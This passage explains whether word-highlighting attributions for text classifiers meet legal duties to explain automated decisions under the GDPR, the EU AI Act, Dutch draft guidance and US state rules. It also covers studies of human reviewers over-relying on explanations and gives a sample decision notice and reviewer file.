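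Attributions can still provide evidence that a decision was unfair, and they have exposed bad cues that accuracy figures had hidden. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that their newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. If a school had used such a classifier to filter messages, this finding would have been a good reason to stop, even though most of the classifier's decisions were correct.

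A single decisive cue that has nothing to do with the label is enough to show that the classifier had no proper basis for its decision. A map without suspicious words doesn't show that the decision was sound, since the comment with 25 dialect forms also had a reasonable-looking map.

An attribution could help a wrongly accused student in the same way. Suppose the highlighted phrases are headings that the assignment required every student to use. The student can ask the university to remove the headings and score the essay again. If the score falls below the threshold, the student has shown that the flag depended on words the instructor had chosen.

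## What people are owed, and how they use explanations

A student can ask a university to score an essay again without its headings, but the university can refuse unless the law entitles the student to an answer. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act can both do so. Neither law mentions heat maps, so whether a list of highlighted words is enough depends on what each law requires an organisation to explain.

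### Which decisions the GDPR covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide its own safeguards.

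Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to see the data an organisation holds about them. For decisions covered by Article 22, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences.

Article 22 of the GDPR clearly covers a classifier that rejects job applicants by itself, because the regulation's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. It is less certain that the article covers deleting a comment, because losing a comment may not affect the writer significantly. Decisions based on an essay detector may fall outside Article 22, because a member of staff usually makes the accusation.

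A decision can still count as automated when a person is involved. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (case C-634/21). As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract. By the same reasoning, a supplier's score for a job reference could count as the decision if the employer almost always follows it.

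### What the Court of Justice requires

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much an organisation has to explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. To explain the rating, the company told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good.

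The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It must do this even if the system is complex. Providing a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. Giving an applicant BERT's 110 million weights would therefore not meet the requirement either.

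An expert appointed by the Austrian court had asked for much more, including the formula, the woman's value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so the woman could check the calculation. If the company considers such information a trade secret, or it contains other people's data, the company must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. An employer therefore can't refuse every explanation just because its supplier keeps the classifier secret.

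The judgment also touches on counterfactual explanations, which tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The Court said that, for profiling like that in the case, the national court "could" find such an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible. It left that assessment to the national court and didn't approve every explanation of this kind.

A list of highlighted words would probably not be a sufficient explanation by itself for a rejected job reference. It doesn't give the threshold, and it omits any other data that affected the decision, such as the applicant's test results. The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal concern. If a heat map fails faithfulness tests on the classifier, there is no good reason to believe it describes the procedure the organisation used, however clear it looks. The GDPR encourages visualisation where appropriate,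 so using colour is not in itself a problem.

Reporting tested changes comes closer to what the Court described. The employer can say that the reference would have passed without "often late". But a text can be changed in far more ways than a credit record, which has a limited number of fields, so the employer has a lot of choice over which change to report. If either of two phrases was enough for rejection, the employer should report the effect of removing both.

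### The AI Act covers decisions that people make with AI

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap that the GDPR leaves for decisions that aren't solely automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right.

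Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications, deciding on admission to education, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing creditworthiness and prioritising emergency patients. General moderation of online comments isn't on the list. It is less clear whether essay detectors are covered. The list includes systems for detecting prohibited behaviour "during tests", which fits an exam better than an essay written at home. However, a university that uses a detector to help set a grade may come under the entry on learning outcomes.

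The date when Article 86 began to apply is also not entirely clear. The AI Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no separate date, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) points out that the amendments don't change the dates of obligations they don't specifically address, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also treats the general date as unchanged.

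However, under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. One reading is that people can already use Article 86, because Annex III identifies the systems the article covers. Another is that no system in Annex III legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply. The first reading follows the stated dates more closely, and an organisation that can already explain its decisions loses little by adopting it.

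Highlighted words alone don't meet this duty. Suppose a recruiter reads a reference, sees a low score from the classifier, interviews the applicant and rejects them. The applicant is entitled to know how much the score counted and what else the decision was based on. An attribution describes the score, but the recruiter has to supply the reasons from the interview.

### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a 31-page draft on the right to an explanation under the GDPR. It asks for two forms of explanation, which Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises:

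| | General explanation | Specific explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When | always, usually before the decision | on request, usually after it |
| Data | all categories of data that the organisation may process | the person's data that counted in this decision |
| Calculation | overall weight of each factor | weights in this decision, and intermediate steps such as scores |
| Connection | how the process generally works | how the person's data led to the result |

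An attribution suits a specific explanation better than a general one, because it concerns one text. The organisation would need evidence from many texts for a general explanation, such as which types of phrases usually lower the score and how often they reverse a decision. Someone who asks for a specific explanation should normally get it within a month, or within three months if the case is complex and the organisation tells them about the delay in the first month.

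According to PPC Land (2026), the draft names SHAP and LIME as ways to calculate the weight of each factor in an individual decision. It also describes comparisons that show which data would have led to a different result. But the authority cites a study that found no available technique complete enough to give people control over a decision, so organisations may have to provide more information.

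The draft is stricter about opaque models, which it describes as non-linear and non-monotone systems, often with many inputs. In a non-monotone model, increasing an input can raise the result in one case and lower it in another, as adding "missed" does depending on whether "never" is present. The authority thinks that no technique yet explains such models well enough for automated decisions. Before using such a model, an organisation must therefore work out whether it can meet its duty to explain.

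A fine-tuned classifier seems to fit this description, although the draft also states that additional techniques can make some neural networks partly transparent. A strict reading of the draft would leave little room for using a fine-tuned classifier to reject applicants without human involvement. That reading is harder to reconcile with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the Court was open to an explanation of how different data would have changed the result, which an organisation can produce for any model it can run. The draft can't override the Court, but it shows how one regulator may judge an organisation that can offer only a heat map.

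Under the draft, a language model's account of its own decision doesn't count as an explanation. The authority gives the example of a model that answers that the square root of 9 is 3 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. The added statement justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the system produced it. This agrees with the hiring experiments, in which the models' output never mentioned race or gender, although both affected the decisions.

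The draft also describes a Finnish man whose loan application an automated system had rejected. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. A comparison like this can reveal discrimination that a heat map does not show.

An Amsterdam court ruling cited in the draft found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for explanations, but explanations based on attributions often need such words to be accurate. If an employer removes a phrase and finds that the reference then passes, it can tell the applicant "without this phrase, your reference would have passed" instead of "the phrase may have contributed to your rejection".

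The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, and the authority said it would use the responses to refine the document. Organisations should check whether the final version has replaced the draft before relying on these details.

### California and Colorado

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology require compliance by 1 January 2027. They apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law that use the technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing and education. A business must give notice before using the technology. If a person asks, it must also explain the logic that produced their result and how it used that result in the decision. Highlighted words could help explain the logic, but not how the business used the result.

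Colorado also has duties that take effect in January 2027. As first passed in 2024, its AI law required an organisation to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how the system contributed to it, and the type and source of the data. Highlighted words fit the "principal reasons" requirement better than they fit any requirement in the European laws, if tests show that those words drove the decision. The legislature has since changed the law, so an employer has to work from the current text.

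### SCHUFA simplifies its score

An organisation that can't explain its model well enough can replace it with a simpler one. SCHUFA did this on 17 March 2026, when it cut the number of attributes in its credit score from about 250 to 12 (Mondaq, 2026). The company holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany. Both Court rulings added to the pressure for transparency.

SCHUFA's new score ranges from 0 to 999 points, and people can recalculate it themselves. Someone with no record of payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a payment problem gets 100, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. If a payment problem is unresolved, SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score.

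These points are the calculation itself, like the product of weight and count in logistic regression, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. The reform also means that consumers and businesses now see the same score. Consumers used to see a general score that differed from the industry-specific scores creditors used, so even a perfect explanation of the consumer's score would not have explained a refusal.

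A transparent score isn't automatically fair. Age is still one of the 12 criteria in SCHUFA's score, and nobody can change their age to get a better result. SCHUFA describes the score as the first fully transparent one in the world, but transparency doesn't measure how many borrowers it misjudges compared with the old model. An organisation making a similar change should publish the error rates of both its old and new models.

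Most of SCHUFA's attributes are dates, counts and records of payments, so the example transfers only partly to text. An employer could replace a classifier of reference letters with a short form with questions about punctuality, qualifications and length of employment, then add up points, but this would lose any other useful information in the letters. If a language model filled in the form from the letter, the result would be a concept bottleneck, with the usual weakness in the step where the model fills in the form.

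### Do highlighted words help reviewers catch errors?

The right to human intervention is useful only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong decision. Highlighted words might help by revealing that the classifier relied on a bad cue, or they might make its answer more persuasive even when it is wrong.

Carton, Mei and Resnick studied this with online comments in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020). Participants, advised by an unreliable classifier, predicted whether people would generally consider a post toxic. Showing them which words had influenced the classifier had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how often they agreed with it, but it made the task less mentally demanding and somewhat changed the kinds of errors they made. Reviewers might therefore tell an employer that highlighting helps, even though they catch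 no more errors.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues found signs of over-reliance in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They used models about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. In two of the three tasks, participants judged the sentiment of reviews, with highlighted words as explanations. The model's advice improved people's decisions. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

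Overall accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 applications right. Without highlights, a reviewer accepts 72 of the 80 correct decisions and overturns 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so 82 final decisions are right. With highlights, the reviewer accepts 76 of the correct decisions but overturns only 6 of the wrong ones. The total is still 82, but four more people are left with an error that the reviewer would have caught without highlights.

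In the crowd-worker study from *More Than Words*, people classifying film reviews also did best without highlights. These experiments mostly used paid participants and familiar kinds of text, so they don't show how a trained recruiter would perform. But given these results, an organisation that claims its highlights improve human review should test that claim on its own reviewers. The test should use cases with known answers and count separately how many classifier errors the reviewers catch.

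The order in which reviewers see information may matter more than the design of the heat map. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice, such as having them decide first. These reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The task was about meals, so the size of the effect may differ for text. Still, having reviewers first read the unmarked reference and write down a decision takes little effort and leaves a record of how often the classifier changed their minds.

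The Dutch authority published separate guidance on human intervention in July 2025 and announced it in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). If reviewers approve almost everything the classifier recommends, it is difficult to argue that they are exercising independent judgment.

### How readers misread highlighting

Even a faithful heat map can mislead readers. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge how important particular words had been to a model. The colours showed this importance directly, but irrelevant properties such as word length still influenced the answers. Readers may therefore assign different importance to "irresponsible" and "late" even if both have the same colour.

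A follow-up study, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), found that the colours of adjacent words also affect how important a word seems. Readers don't necessarily interpret a heat map word by word, even though most attribution methods calculate it that way.

Bar charts and colours adjusted to compensate for the distortion each reduced some of it in the 2022 study. For a notice about a decision, a few phrases with their tested effects are probably clearer than either. Readers are less likely to misunderstand "often late" and a drop from 69 to 27 points than two shades of red, because they don't have to convert a colour into a quantity.

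### Explanations can discourage justified appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, as UCD Smurfit School reports in *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

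| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

The researchers attribute the effect mainly to a sense of fair treatment. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. People have good reason to want an explanation, and a court that gives one treats them better than a court that doesn't.

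An explanation can create this impression without being true. As described, the experiment compared explanations with no explanation, rather than accurate explanations with inaccurate ones. Participants who imagine a ruling cannot check how the AI reached it, and neither can most people who receive a heat map. If a plausible but unfaithful explanation raises trust as much as a faithful one, it will also discourage people who have good grounds to appeal.

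In the earlier example, a detector wrongly flagged 190 student essays. Suppose 60% of those students would appeal without an explanation and 50% would appeal after seeing a convincing heat map. There would be 95 appeals instead of 114, so 19 more students would leave a false accusation unchallenged. (The percentages are invented, because the study measured intentions on a scale and not actual appeals.)

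The Dutch authority expects clear explanations to prevent unnecessary objections, and faithful ones might well do so. A person who learns that the job requires a licence they don't have can see that an appeal is pointless. But a useful explanation should also prompt some people to appeal, such as an applicant who learns they were rejected for the words "often late", which described the trains they inspected. So a fall in appeals doesn't show that explanations work. The organisation should also have reviewers check a random sample of decisions that nobody contested. If errors in that sample increase after it introduces explanations, the explanations may be discouraging people who have good grounds to appeal.

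### A notice to the person

The notice should tell the person what happened, what data counted, what would have changed the result, and how to challenge it. In the job reference example, "often late" and "adequate" both lowered the score. If the classifier made the decision alone, the employer could write:

> We have rejected your application for the post of night supervisor. A computer program made this decision using only the text of your reference, and no member of staff reviewed the result. Your reference scored 27 points out of 100, and the pass mark is 50. It would have passed without the phrase "often late" (scoring 69) or with "excellent" in place of "adequate" (scoring 57). The program does not check whether a reference is true, and the score is not the probability that you would do the job well. If the reference is wrong, or the program has misread it, you have until 30 November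 to tell us. A member of staff who can change the decision will then read the full reference and your comments. You can ask for a copy of the data we used and a fuller explanation. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

The notice reports two changes because either would have been enough, and it doesn't suggest that the applicant should have altered the reference. It mentions the right to a human review because many people don't know they have it. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that PPC Land cites, almost two in five didn't know.

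Quoting a reference can reveal what another person wrote in confidence. The employer then has to balance the applicant's rights against the referee's and, if it withholds something, tell the applicant that the information is incomplete and why. The Dutch draft recommends presenting explanations in layers, so a fuller version could add the general workings of the system and the results of other edits. If the employer includes the heat map at all, it should go in this fuller version, with a plain explanation of its colours.

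A notice to a student accused of using AI also has to separate the detector's score from the accusation. It should give the detector's error rate on comparable human-written essays and list any other evidence. The student should be able to submit drafts or a version history and explain the work in person.

### A file for the reviewer

The reviewer needs more information than the applicant does, but not all at once. The reviewer should read the unmarked text and the applicant's comments first, and write down a provisional decision before opening the rest of the file.

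| Contents | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Full text and the person's comments | whether the classifier missed context, a correction or a quotation |
| Model version, score, threshold and date | whether the explanation concerns the model that made the decision, and how close the decision was |
| Attribution method, settings, units and seeds | whether someone else can reproduce the highlights |
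| Results of tests on this classifier | whether the method finds planted shortcuts and beats random words |
| Scores for edited texts, including edits that changed nothing | which phrases mattered alone and which only together |
| Decisions from equivalent models | whether the result depended on a random seed |
| Error rates at this threshold for relevant groups | whether the classifier often fails on texts like this one |
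| Evidence from outside the text | whether the conclusion about the person is true |

Calculating error rates by group can require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin. The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow organisations to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must also restrict access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The reviewer needs only the resulting error rates.

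The file should also record the final decision and the reviewer's own reasons. A reviewer who upholds a rejection should be able to point to the incidents described in the reference and explain why they matter for the job, because "the classifier highlighted 'often late'" is not a sufficient reason. When a reviewer overturns a decision, the developer should receive the case, since ten reversals involving the same phrase may reveal a shortcut that no single heat map made obvious.
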